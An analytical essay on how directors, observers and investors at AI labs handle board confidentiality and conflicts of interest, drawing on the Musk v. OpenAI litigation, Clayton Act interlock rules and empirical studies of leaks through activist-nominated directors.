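On May 29, 2015, the court vacated its decision in the case under Rule 60, which allows a court to set aside a judgment, so lawyers can no longer cite it as binding precedent. Its main point is still sound, because it came from older Delaware cases that forbid directors to act against their company's interests, and Laster gave the same warning about improper purposes in *Hyde Park*. The case is also still a useful example of the penalty problem, which is that a director whose leak does no measurable harm may face only a small penalty in court.

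### What changes for a charity, its founders and its donors

A charity's director has the same wide access to information. *Kirby v. Kirby* (1987), the Delaware ruling that first treated directors as joint clients, involved a corporation without stock, the legal form Delaware charities use. Four siblings were its directors until one removed the other three. The judge let those three see legal advice from their time on the board.

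Sharing information with outsiders is harder to justify at a charity, because it has no stockholders who can appoint a director to watch over their investment. The director has to ask whether telling an outsider serves the charity's purpose and whether the board has allowed it. Telling a donor about a new research programme might bring in another gift, but it would be difficult to defend telling them which researchers are unhappy.

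Some nonprofits do have members who elect directors, and California may treat them more strictly than Delaware treats investors. JD Supra's *California And Vice Chancellor Laster Are 180˚ Apart* contrasts *Hyde Park* with *Coley v. Eskaton* (2020), a California case about disclosures by a director whom a nonprofit's controlling member had elected. California law could matter for OpenAI, even though a company's home state normally supplies the law on its internal affairs. In the January 2026 order published by FindLaw, Gonzalez Rogers applied a California statute to the Delaware nonprofit when deciding whether Musk could sue, reasoning that OpenAI had its headquarters, main activities and charitable assets in California. Another judge could apply similar reasoning to a director's disclosures, although Gonzalez Rogers did not have to decide that question.

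The date of a message also matters. Musk was a co-chair, director and member of OpenAI until February 2018, and until then he was entitled to see nearly everything that belonged to OpenAI. When Zilis offered to stay "close and friendly", she was an unpaid adviser, not a director, so a director's duty of confidentiality did not bind her. Any duty she had would have come from her role as an adviser and whatever she had agreed with OpenAI.

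After he resigned, Musk was a former founder and donor with no board seat, membership, shares or right to choose a director. Judge Gonzalez Rogers let him sue as a donor, but a donor who sues gets documents under the court's supervision and has no right to hear board business privately from a director. According to OpenAI's (2025) request for judgment before trial, Musk had access to its tax filings and audited accounts before the lawsuit.

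An investor without a director on the board is somewhat better placed to get information. Before suing, Icahn's funds used a Delaware law that lets stockholders ask to inspect company records. Illumina offered some documents if the funds signed a confidentiality agreement, but they never replied. A founder who expects to leave a charity could negotiate similar access in exchange for further donations, such as a yearly report on how the charity spent the money. An informal promise to keep advising, like the one Musk gave, is a poor substitute because it doesn't specify what the adviser may see.

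Zilis would have had a weaker defence than Teno for passing board secrets to Musk. Icahn's funds owned stock and had nominated Teno, while Altman had invited Zilis onto the board. Her job would not have helped either. Fioravanti noted that Icahn's side had cited no case in which a director's ordinary duties to an employer overrode the duties owed to the company.

Her best argument would have been that she had permission. The founders had used her to reach Musk for years, and Altman had sent Musk draft investment terms himself. An executive acting with the organisation's authority can lawfully brief a donor or ask a director to do it. But permission to discuss Musk's moods, or to pass on one message, does not cover everything in the board papers. If she had shared those papers without the board's approval, she would probably have breached her duty, though nobody has published a message in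 which she shared them.

### Three pieces of information and three recipients

Suppose a partner in a venture fund sits on a lab's board. The fund has a contractual right to fill that seat, and nothing in the contract or the lab's policies stops the director from reporting back to the fund. The director knows an unreleased model's launch date and the terms of the lab's next financing, and has a list of staff who are likely to leave. None of this is public, and the board has not authorised anyone to release it.

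| Information | The fund that appointed the director | A founder who left and still donates | A rival lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch date | Lawful, for monitoring the investment | Unlawful without permission | Unlawful |
| Staff likely to leave | Lawful if the fund uses it to help the lab | Unlawful without permission | Unlawful |
| Financing terms | Usually lawful, but not to help the fund bargain against the lab | Unlawful without permission | Unlawful |

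The director may tell the fund the launch date because the fund has a director partly to track the lab's progress. The fund may not pass the date on to other companies it invests in. If the lab's shares trade on an exchange, the fund also can't use the news to buy or sell them. Fioravanti thought most activist investors would prefer not to receive this kind of information because it limits their trading.

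The staff list is more sensitive. The fund could use it to suggest a pay rise for an engineer the lab can't replace. But if the fund used it to recruit that engineer for another company it owns, the director could be liable for handing over the list, even though the fund was entitled to know about staffing in general.

The director can tell the fund the financing terms if the fund isn't taking part in the deal. If the fund is bidding, knowing what other investors have offered would give it an advantage in negotiating with the lab, so the board should openly form a committee without the director and negotiate through that. If the board instead meets in secret, it may lose in court. In a 1996 case described by Fioravanti, a company excluded an investor's director from meetings about buying back the investor's shares, and the judge gave the investor the information anyway.

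The departed donor has no right to any of the three, however much they have given. The board could decide to share the financing terms, perhaps because it hopes the donor will contribute, but one director can't make that decision alone.

Disclosure to a rival is the easiest case to judge. A rival could use inside information to time its own launch to overshadow the lab's, approach unhappy staff, or outbid the lab's investors. A director who passes on such information helps a competitor and harms the lab, even if the director wasn't paid or was talking to a spouse. Competition-law limits on directors shared between rivals are a separate matter.

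The recipient can be liable too. In California, a person who knows that someone else is breaching a duty and gives "substantial assistance or encouragement" can be sued for aiding the breach. Musk used this rule against Microsoft. It would also apply to an outsider who urged a director to leak.

### When an agent's knowledge counts as one's own

Information can also hurt the person who receives it. The law can treat a person as knowing what their agent knows, which is called imputed knowledge. If a homebuyer's agent learns that the house's foundation is cracked, the buyer will usually struggle to claim later that the seller hid the crack, even if the agent never told the buyer about it. Without this rule, people could avoid responsibility by telling their agents not to pass on bad news.

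Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, a person is treated as knowing what their agent knows only if the fact matters to the agent's work for them. The rule doesn't apply if the agent is secretly working against that person or owes someone else a duty not to pass the fact on.

Zilis's position therefore changed when she became a director. In 2018 and 2019 Musk was paying her to work on his AI interests, which she said included OpenAI. A court could reasonably have treated what she learned about the planned for-profit company as his knowledge, if it had needed to. From 2020 she owed OpenAI a duty of confidentiality, so what she learned as a director should not have counted as his knowledge unless she told him. This matters for the $2 billion that Microsoft invested in March 2021, while she was on the board, because the investment came before the August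 2021 cut-off for Musk's fraud claim.

The public parts of OpenAI's heavily redacted October 2025 motion rely on what Musk himself had said and received, so OpenAI did not need the doctrine. Musk testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". He had also received Altman's drafts about the for-profit company, and after seeing press coverage of its launch, he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it.

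By law, the time limit for Musk to sue could start before he knew much. Under a California case that OpenAI cited, it starts when a person learns facts that should make them suspicious enough to investigate. Regular inside news is therefore risky for someone who may want to sue. The other side can argue that the time limit started on the date of any update that would worry a reasonable person, even if the update left out the most important facts.

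### The timing question in court

In January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers declined to decide the timing question before trial because she found real disputes of fact about when Musk discovered the alleged wrongdoing or should have done so. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually, that its announcements were "bare bones", and that he could not have understood the whole picture until 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public. He pointed to Altman's assurance in 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit". OpenAI argued that he knew enough by 2017, or at the latest by 2019. The order also mentions Musk's public comment in September 2020 that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft."

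On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had brought his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they never got past the first question on the verdict form. Their verdict interrupted a hearing on remedies, where Musk's expert had just begun explaining how he traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

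The verdict was advisory, so the judge still had to decide. She accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims from the bench, including the claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. She said a short written ruling would follow.

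Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality", while OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said it was "a substantive one". Both are partly right, because the jury decided what Musk knew or should have known years before he sued, but not whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity.

The outcome of the case depended on what Musk learned and when, but the jury gave no reasons, so nobody can say how much Zilis's updates contributed. They probably weren't essential. Altman messaged Musk directly and described the new company in more detail, and Musk's 2020 comment showed that he was following its dealings with Microsoft. Zilis's emails mainly made it harder for Musk to present himself as a distant donor who had lost track of OpenAI. His claim to have discovered the change late would have been more believable if he had cut off contact in 2018 and asked nobody for news.

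OpenAI had also raised a defence called "unclean hands", under which a court can refuse to help someone who has behaved badly in the same matter. It cited Musk's efforts to hire its staff for a competing AI business. Law360 reports that jurors didn't decide on this defence because they had already found that he sued too late. The defence concerned Musk's conduct, and OpenAI's counterclaims, which the court had set aside for a second phase, were also against him, so the verdict left open whether Zilis had breached a duty to OpenAI.

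Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge had suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the date Musk's time to sue ran out was a question of fact. Appeals courts are much more reluctant to overturn a finding of fact than to correct a mistake about the law.

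## Directors and observers tied to investors and rival firms

Investors and rival firms seldom hide their connections to a lab's board. Anyone could look up that Reid Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board while he was an OpenAI director, or that Adam D'Angelo ran Quora. OpenAI's other directors had to work out what information could pass through these ties, but they did not have to discover the ties themselves, as they did with the identity of the father of Zilis's twins.

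Leaks of commercial information are hard to trace because a director can act on the information without telling anyone. Suppose a lab's board hears in February that the lab will halve its prices in April. A director who runs one of the lab's customers can put off signing a two-year contract. Lawyers will find no text message about it later, and the director may not even notice that the board meeting influenced the decision.

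### Reid Hoffman at OpenAI, Microsoft and Inflection

Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn, which Microsoft bought in 2016, and was an early backer of OpenAI. The *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) repeats an allegation from Musk's lawsuit that Hoffman served on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI from March 2017 to March 2023. The document is a brief in which the two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the FTC, gave their views on part of the case. Microsoft agreed to three investments in OpenAI in that period, so if those dates are right, Hoffman was a director of both the buyer and the seller each time.

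Hoffman knew things about Microsoft and OpenAI that each would have liked to know about the other. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted by Heath (2026) in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Microsoft's board at first approved an investment of $2 billion in 2019, then settled on $1 billion in the hope that a smaller sum would push OpenAI to sell products. OpenAI's negotiators would have benefited from knowing that the board had been willing to invest twice as much. It is unclear whether Hoffman took part in the board's decision.

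In October 2022, Altman wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that Hoffman had been "instrumental" in getting the first Microsoft deal done and had supported OpenAI when nobody else would.

Altman was listing Hoffman's merits because Hoffman had just co-founded Inflection, a rival AI lab. Sutskever felt "betrayed". Hoffman had told Sutskever that he could not imagine him objecting to the new company. Altman was more forgiving, and thought Hoffman cared much more about OpenAI than about Inflection but had made a careless decision because he liked being able to call himself a co-founder.

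Hoffman talked to Sutskever about Inflection, whereas OpenAI says Zilis did not disclose Musk's plans for xAI. But Hoffman, who had co-founded Inflection, a competing lab, remained a director for about five more months and was entitled to read the board's papers. In that time OpenAI released ChatGPT and agreed to Microsoft's $10 billion investment. Nobody has produced evidence that he passed any board papers to Inflection.

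His new company also changed how OpenAI dealt with investors. Altman wrote that OpenAI now had enough leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back competitors. Brockman planned to ask Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, whether he would buy shares on that condition. Such a promise prevents some conflicts, because an investor with money in only one lab has less reason to pass information to another.

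Hoffman and Zilis both left in March 2023, during a series of departures that shrank the board that year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had thought it impossible until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures created that majority. Hoffman and Zilis had good reasons to leave, but Altman had lost two friendly directors when the board fired him eight months later.

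### What Microsoft's observer added

Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board when Altman returned in November 2023. Gizmodo's *Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI Gets a Boost From Lina Khan's FTC* names the observer as Dee Templeton, who held the position until July 2024. Templeton ran partnerships and operations in Microsoft's technology and research division. An observer can attend meetings and read board papers but normally does not owe the company a director's duties, so any limit on what Templeton could repeat would have come mainly from an agreement with OpenAI.

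Microsoft already knew a great deal about OpenAI through other channels. Under the 2021 agreement, it could sell products based on any OpenAI model short of AGI and place up to ten employees at OpenAI's offices. The 2023 agreement extended its rights to all of OpenAI's intellectual property, again excluding AGI, and raised the limit to twenty employees. Heath takes these terms from the filing by Musk's lawyers, who wanted to make Microsoft's hold over OpenAI look strong. The terms are probably accurate, though, because Microsoft could easily have corrected any misquotation of its own contract.

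Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also briefed Microsoft himself. In March 2018, he told the company about plans for a commercial venture, and in February 2022 he shared a restructuring plan. That plan would have weakened the board's power, since one of its aims, according to the ruling published by FindLaw, was to remove the nonprofit from formal control.

A draft book chapter co-written by Nadella describes a dinner at Bill Gates's house on August 24, 2022, where Altman showed GPT-4 to some of Microsoft's top researchers. OpenAI's directors saw a demonstration of the model that summer, so the Microsoft researchers may have seen it about as early as the directors did.

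Microsoft did not know what OpenAI's directors thought of Altman. Toner confirmed in testimony that they fired him without consulting Microsoft or any other investor, as Field and Lopatto (2026) reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*. An observer could have warned Microsoft of such trouble if the directors had discussed it in a meeting the observer attended. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat, it lost access to board discussions but kept its contracts, and with them most of its technical and commercial information.

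### Adam D'Angelo and Poe

Quora's Poe gives users access to language models from several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic. D'Angelo could therefore learn things as an OpenAI director that were useful to Quora, such as a coming price change or a plan to build a feature Poe already had. He could also learn things from Quora's dealings with Anthropic that were useful to OpenAI. If Anthropic told Quora about an unreleased model in confidence, he would have to keep that from OpenAI's board.

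OpenAI's directors talked repeatedly between summer 2022 and April 2023 about which conflicts they would accept. In her deposition, quoted by Heath, Toner said that they would not accept close involvement with a company training its own advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's. That excluded Hoffman's involvement with Inflection but allowed D'Angelo's with Quora, which used other companies' models.

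Toner was therefore surprised in April 2023, when Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large and that he seemed to need to step down. She objected that D'Angelo did not meet the agreed test. Brockman then added that D'Angelo's dual role as customer and director was making communication difficult inside OpenAI. Toner persuaded Altman to speak to D'Angelo before going further. She said she later learned that Altman had never tried to solve the communication problem and had told D'Angelo only that he disliked Poe's use of Anthropic's models.

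Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse, because D'Angelo had become a more active director after seeing GPT-4. Her suspicion is reasonable, since the stated reason changed as soon as she challenged it. But she later voted with D'Angelo to fire Altman, so she has a reason to favor this account.

Brockman's complaint was fair, whatever his motive. An OpenAI employee who gets an angry email from D'Angelo about a service outage can't easily tell whether he is asking for help as a customer or giving an order as a director. The board's test did not cover this problem. It identified competitors fairly well, but a company that trains no models can still benefit from knowing a lab's prices and launch dates.

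Sutskever testified that D'Angelo was probably the director who asked him to write his 52-page memo against Altman. D'Angelo kept his seat on OpenAI's board after Altman returned, and he still holds it.

### The approach to Anthropic in November 2023

OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. That weekend, the four remaining directors discussed merging with Anthropic, a direct competitor founded by former OpenAI employees.

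Sutskever, one of the four, gave his account under oath on October 1, 2025. He said the contact took place on the Saturday or possibly the Sunday, and that he did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. The proposal was for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Toner told the other directors about it on a board call. They then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei.

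Sutskever recalled that Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended very soon after they began. He did not know what the obstacles were. He said he was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

Toner disputes much of Sutskever's account. In a public post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, she wrote that she had not made the call with Anthropic happen and that Sutskever was wrong to remember the other directors as supportive. The same article reports that Sutskever named her as the person who suggested the merger, but he had said he didn't know who made the first approach.

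The jury heard Toner's deposition in May 2026. Field and Lopatto report that the board had also discussed making Dario Amodei OpenAI's chief executive, and that Toner thought the merger "was an option worth considering among our set of difficult options." This is weaker than the support Sutskever remembered, but he hated the idea and could easily have mistaken her willingness to consider it for enthusiasm. In both accounts, the board discussed a merger and nothing came of it.

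Sarah Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, used the deposition to suggest why Toner might have favoured Anthropic. Her questions linked Toner to Daniela Amodei through Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where Toner had once worked and which Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had helped lead. Eddy also raised an article in which Toner had compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever confirmed the marriage but had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link to Open Philanthropy.

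These connections may explain why Toner could reach Anthropic's leaders quickly. They are poor evidence that she put Anthropic's interests first, since none of them shows that she stood to gain from a merger or owed Anthropic anything. Other directors had interests in the outcome. D'Angelo's company bought models from both labs. According to a text from OpenAI's chief operating officer, quoted by Heath, Sutskever held vested OpenAI shares worth about $4 billion. A merger could have changed their value.

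The contact also differs from a leak because the directors joined the call with Anthropic together. A board may discuss a merger with a rival if it believes this serves the organisation, even if the merger would be unwise or antitrust regulators would later block it. Altman's firing was already public by that weekend, but Anthropic did learn that OpenAI's board might hand control to a competitor, which would have been useful when recruiting OpenAI's staff. Neither Sutskever's testimony nor the reports of Toner's testimony mention anyone giving Anthropic technical secrets.

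### The ban on interlocking directorates

An interlocking directorate exists when one person, or two agents of one firm, serve on the boards of competing companies. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law from 1914, forbids anyone to be a director or board-appointed officer (such as a chief executive) of two competing corporations at the same time. The government doesn't have to show that the arrangement raised prices or that anyone passed on a secret. Congress banned the arrangement itself because rivals who share a director can easily coordinate their plans.

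The ban has financial thresholds, which rise or fall each year with the size of the economy. In January 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission stated that it applied only if both companies had capital, surplus and undivided profits of more than $48,559,000. Even then, the companies are exempt in any of these cases:

- Either company's competing sales are below $4,855,900.
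- Either company's competing sales are below 2% of its own total sales.
- Each company's competing sales are below 4% of its own total sales.

Under these exemptions, a technology company with $200 billion in yearly sales could sell almost $4 billion of products that compete with an AI lab's and still share a director with it. A new lab with billions in funding and no product yet is also exempt, although its plans may be the ones a rival most wants to know. The law also gives directors a year to resolve the conflict if their two companies begin to compete after they were elected.

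Applied to OpenAI's directors and observer, the ban is less of an obstacle than it sounds.

| Person | Outside role | Main difficulty for a section 8 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman | Director of Microsoft | OpenAI sold little in his early years on the board, and Microsoft's competing sales may have been below 2% of its total |
| Hoffman | Co-founder of Inflection | He would have to be a director or officer there, and a new lab may have had too few sales |
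| Templeton | Microsoft executive | An observer is not formally a director |
| D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Poe's competing sales may have been too small, and he had a year's grace from when the companies began to compete |
| Zilis | Executive at Neuralink | She had no known position at xAI, so a court would have to find that she was its agent |

A company can also break the law by choosing someone to serve on a competitor's board as its agent. Courts ask whether the company is in effect acting as the director through that person. Without this rule, Microsoft could get around the law by sending one vice-president to OpenAI's board and another to a rival lab's. The rule does not cover a director who has children with a competitor's founder unless she also represents his company.

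### The agencies' brief and the fate of Musk's claim

In November 2024, Musk asked the court to stop OpenAI and Microsoft from benefiting from information they had obtained through Hoffman's and Templeton's seats. OpenAI replied that there was nothing left to decide, because neither Hoffman nor Templeton was still connected to its board.

The agencies filed their brief on January 10, 2025, four days before a hearing on Musk's request. They took no position on the facts but rejected OpenAI's legal argument, relying on *TRW*, a 1981 Ninth Circuit decision. The director in that case had resigned from the competing company and sworn to avoid such positions in future, but the court still let the case continue. A company that has ended an interlock must show that it is very unlikely to break the same law again.

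The agencies added that a director's resignation does not remove the information the other company already has. The harm to competition can last for as long as the information "remains sensitive and in their possession". At an AI lab, how long information stays sensitive depends on its type. By January 2025, Hoffman had been gone for 22 months and Templeton for only six. Most of what Hoffman knew about unreleased models would have been public or out of date by then, but details of a long-term computing contract could still have been useful to a competitor.

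The brief is a little inconsistent about observers. One passage states flatly that a person can't escape liability by serving as an observer, while the next says that an observer "may be" a director "in certain circumstances". A memo from the law firm Cadwalader, *Board Observers Are Subject to the Antitrust Laws' Prohibition on Interlocking Directorates*, takes the broader reading. *Disconnecting Companies* (2025), from the law firm BCLP, described the brief as a late push by the government to expand liability. A brief is only an argument, so a lab can't be sure how a court would treat its observers. Giving a competitor an observer seat on the assumption that section 8 doesn't apply would still be risky.

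The agencies also argued that an interlock outside the exact wording of section 8 could be an unfair method of competition under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, for example if it helped rivals exchange confidential information. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became the commission's chair later that month, supported the filing but wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that he would have left out the section 5 argument.

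Companies sometimes concede before a court rules. In December 2024, after the Justice Department looked into its stake in the games company Epic, the Chinese technology company Tencent removed two directors from Epic's board and gave up its right to appoint directors or observers there. In November 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Clayton Act Scrutiny’s Rise Calls for Board Interlock Review* was still warning companies to check their boards for interlocks.

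In late January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft asked the court to dismiss Musk's suit, calling his allegations "conclusory". On March 4, Gonzalez Rogers refused to grant the injunction. Musk had also made a related antitrust claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had together told investors not to fund competitors. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) reports that his side offered newspaper articles as evidence but no statement from any investor. Gonzalez Rogers found no direct evidence of an agreement between the two companies, and wrote that a close business relationship "cannot by itself impute the one's behavior to the other".

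The 2022 messages about Hoffman and Collison, which became public in January 2026, show that OpenAI's leaders had considered asking investors for such promises. They do not show that Microsoft was involved.

The jury that reached the 2026 verdict did not consider the interlock claim, which concerned whether Hoffman or Templeton had served unlawfully. Gonzalez Rogers had split the case into two phases in April 2025. According to FindLaw, the claims still in the first phase by January 2026 were about Musk's donations and Microsoft's alleged role in misusing them.

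### Measuring leaks through activist directors

The best numbers on leaks through investor-nominated directors concern activist hedge funds, which buy shares in a company and press it to change. The company often settles by giving the fund's nominees seats on its board. *Activist Directors and Agency Costs* (Bishop, Coffee and colleagues, 2019) covers 475 such settlements from 2000 to 2015.

One study looked at whether share prices moved before companies published important news. It used 635,450 8-Ks, the forms on which US public companies announce such news, filed by 7,799 companies. Suppose a share costs $100, rises to $106 in the days before an announcement, and reaches $110 once the news is out. About 60% of the move came early, which suggests that some traders already knew or had guessed the news.

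They then compared companies that had accepted an activist's nominee with similar companies that had not. Leakage, measured as the early share of price moves, rose by an estimated 25 to 27 percentage points more at the companies that had accepted a nominee, which is a very large effect.

The increase in leakage came from hedge funds, not other activist investors, and was driven by directors who were employees of the fund. Outsiders whom a fund nominated, such as industry professionals, did not have this effect. About 70% of the funds' slates included an employee. Leakage was concentrated in settlements without a confidentiality provision, and most settlements had none.

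Other traders seemed to expect leaks. After an activist's nominee joined the board, dealers widened the gap between the prices at which they would buy and sell the company's shares, as they do when they fear trading with better-informed customers. Over five days, companies' shares gained 4.2% more than expected when a settlement put only people from outside the fund on the board, and 1.97% more when the new directors included a fund employee. The gain was 2.02% when the settlement restricted information sharing and 0.42% when it did not.

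The main objection is that activists choose their targets. A fund often wants a company to sell itself, and other investors who know this may watch the company closely and guess its next announcement without inside information. The difference between companies that added a fund employee to the board and those that added an outside nominee partly answers this objection, because activists had targeted both groups. But funds might send their own staff to the companies where a sale is most likely. Companies that insist on confidentiality may also be more careful in other ways, so the confidentiality provision may account for only part of the apparent benefit.

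The study also can't identify who traded, and Bishop and colleagues didn't determine whether any particular trade was illegal. They suspected that other hedge funds following the lead activist might be among those who benefited. Their result is an average across companies, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of activist directors leak information.

The findings apply only partly to AI labs. Anthropic has been listed on Nasdaq since November 2026, so someone could profit by trading on its board's confidential information. But a hedge fund would struggle to force its way onto the board, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors and the co-founders hold a majority of the votes for the remaining seats. The more likely recipient of board information is a large technology company that invests in a lab and sells competing products. It could use the information to plan a launch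 or set a price, which a study of share prices might not detect. The result about employees probably still applies, since an executive who works full-time for an investor returns to the investor's office after each board meeting.

### What investors' directors contribute

*The Determinants and Consequences of Appointing Activist Directors* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) points out that activist funds' directors take on duties to all shareholders, and that inside information can limit a fund's freedom to trade. Funds are eager for board seats despite these constraints. Bishop and colleagues suggest that profits from informed trading may make activism more attractive than it should be. A more favorable explanation is that funds expect to make the company more valuable.

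*Activist directors*, a study of 3,259 activist campaigns from 2004 to 2016, identified 1,623 directors whom companies had appointed in response. These directors were more likely than other new directors to have finance and accounting skills, and companies sold off more of their businesses after they arrived. *Activist-appointed Directors* found that companies rose more in value after appointing activists' independent nominees than they did after appointing other directors or after an activist intervened without getting a seat. Activists may be good at picking companies that were about to improve anyway, so the directors may not have caused all of the gain.

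A sceptical director can also improve proposals that never come to a close vote. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Activist Hedge Funds Deserve Representation on Corporate Boards* (2022) describes a model in which managers control what the board learns about a project. Suppose 30 of every 100 projects are good, and the board approves any project that seems at least 50% likely to be good. Managers can design their presentations so that all 30 good projects and 30 of the bad ones look equally promising. The board then approves all 60, half of them bad.

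If an activist director then makes the board insist on 75%, managers have to produce more revealing evidence and can get only 10 bad projects approved alongside the 30 good ones. The board approves fewer projects, but a much larger share of them are good. Managers are worse off because they have to prepare better proposals and lose some of the projects they wanted.

This is relevant to labs because their directors depend heavily on what executives show them, and a director with outside business contacts has another source of information. In Toner's account, quoted by Heath, founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo whether the OpenAI Startup Fund's interests conflicted with those of OpenAI's own investors. The fund backed young companies and gave them help from OpenAI's engineers. D'Angelo emailed the board to find out more, and the directors learned that Altman owned the fund. Altman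 had not told them, although he was supposed to be a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

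## Directors tied to funders, governments and safety organisations

A director who works for a charity, think tank or government agency rarely stands to profit from a lab's prices or launch dates. But the director may want the lab to release models more slowly, fund safety research or support a new law, and may work mostly with people who want the same things.

Labs recruit such people because few others can judge whether a model is dangerous, and because a lab with a public purpose needs directors who care about that purpose. The AI safety field was tiny when OpenAI began. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that it wanted close involvement with a lab that was working towards transformative AI and employed top researchers, and that it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. People who wanted to make advanced AI safer therefore had few possible employers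 or funders. Many also knew one another through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. By the time one of them was senior enough to join a lab's board, they had probably worked for, advised or taken money from someone else with an interest in that lab.

### Holden Karnofsky and the $30 million grant

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed giving $10 million a year for three years, with a seat on OpenAI's board for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. The $30 million grant was nearly as large as the total of about $38 million that Elon Musk gave over several years. Open Philanthropy got no shares, and it justified the grant mainly by the influence it expected to have.

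Open Philanthropy also hoped to understand AI research better through the partnership, and it planned to review whether its involvement had changed what OpenAI did. Karnofsky expected to visit OpenAI about once a week, and he could hardly help with that review without using what he saw there. OpenAI's staff read the grant page before publication, so OpenAI had at least accepted the general idea that Open Philanthropy would learn from the partnership. But it had not necessarily agreed to let Karnofsky tell Open Philanthropy everything in the board papers, such as what another donor had promised.

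A director who controls grants can also make it financially risky for a lab to ignore their opinion. Altman reportedly said in 2017 that Karnofsky might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, and Zilis passed this on to Musk. The account is third-hand, but if it is right, a director with a say in OpenAI's structure also had influence over a grant that depended on the outcome. Karnofsky may have believed that a nonprofit would serve the mission better, but his colleagues would have found it hard to weigh his argument without thinking about the money.

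Karnofsky's personal ties, unlike Zilis's, were public from the start. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's directors could therefore allow for these ties if Karnofsky praised Amodei's work or asked for a bigger safety team.

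The disclosure did not settle how the ties should be handled. Open Philanthropy relied heavily on its technical advisers to judge which labs mattered. It consulted them about the $30 million grant but did not state whether Amodei and Christiano had advised on funding their own employer.

Karnofsky's role on the board raised a similar problem. He was there to oversee safety work, and from 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. A director who oversees a housemate's team may hear at home about problems that the chief executive would never have reported, but may also find it awkward to conclude that the team is doing badly.

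The disclosure also went out of date. Both Amodeis became vice-presidents at OpenAI, and Karnofsky married Daniela. In 2021 the siblings and several colleagues founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky left OpenAI's board that year. His closest ties were now to people competing with OpenAI. If he knew about their plan while he was still a director, he was in much the same position as Zilis in early 2023, and OpenAI could not have learned of the plan from a note about an engagement in 2017.

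After resigning, he no longer had access to new board papers, but he still knew what was in the earlier ones. Nobody has published evidence that he passed anything from them to Anthropic. Anthropic's founders had little need of him for technical secrets, since they had done much of the research themselves. They could have learned more from board papers about OpenAI's finances and its plans for dealing with investors.

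Public disclosures like this one soon became rare. According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, the funder generally stopped publishing them in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of its staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important for understanding a grant. A board can manage a conflict without a public notice if the director tells the other directors, but people outside the charity can't ask whether its board has dealt with a tie they don't know about.

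### Helen Toner's paper

Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, was an OpenAI director while working at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre that advises policymakers. In October 2023, CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she co-wrote about how governments can tell whether AI developers mean what they say. CSET describes the paper's subject as "costly signals", meaning actions that would hurt someone who was bluffing. Holding back a finished model is one example because the lab gives up sales, which it would not do by falsely promising to be careful.

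In one of the paper's examples, Toner and her co-authors argued that Anthropic had shown restraint by delaying its Claude model until another company released a similar product. They wrote that this avoided the "frantic corner-cutting" that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged.

In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Altman had complained to colleagues about the paper. He thought it could damage OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and that any criticism from a director carried a lot of weight. Toner defended it as an academic analysis of how hard it is for the public to understand the intentions of countries and companies that develop AI. OpenAI's leaders discussed removing her from the board. Axios (2023) described the paper as one source of tension between Altman and the directors who fired him.

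Altman had a point that a director's criticism carries weight. Readers who knew Toner was on the board might suppose she had seen something worse inside the company, and a regulator might quote her for the same reason. A director can therefore hurt a lab by publishing an opinion, even one based entirely on public facts.

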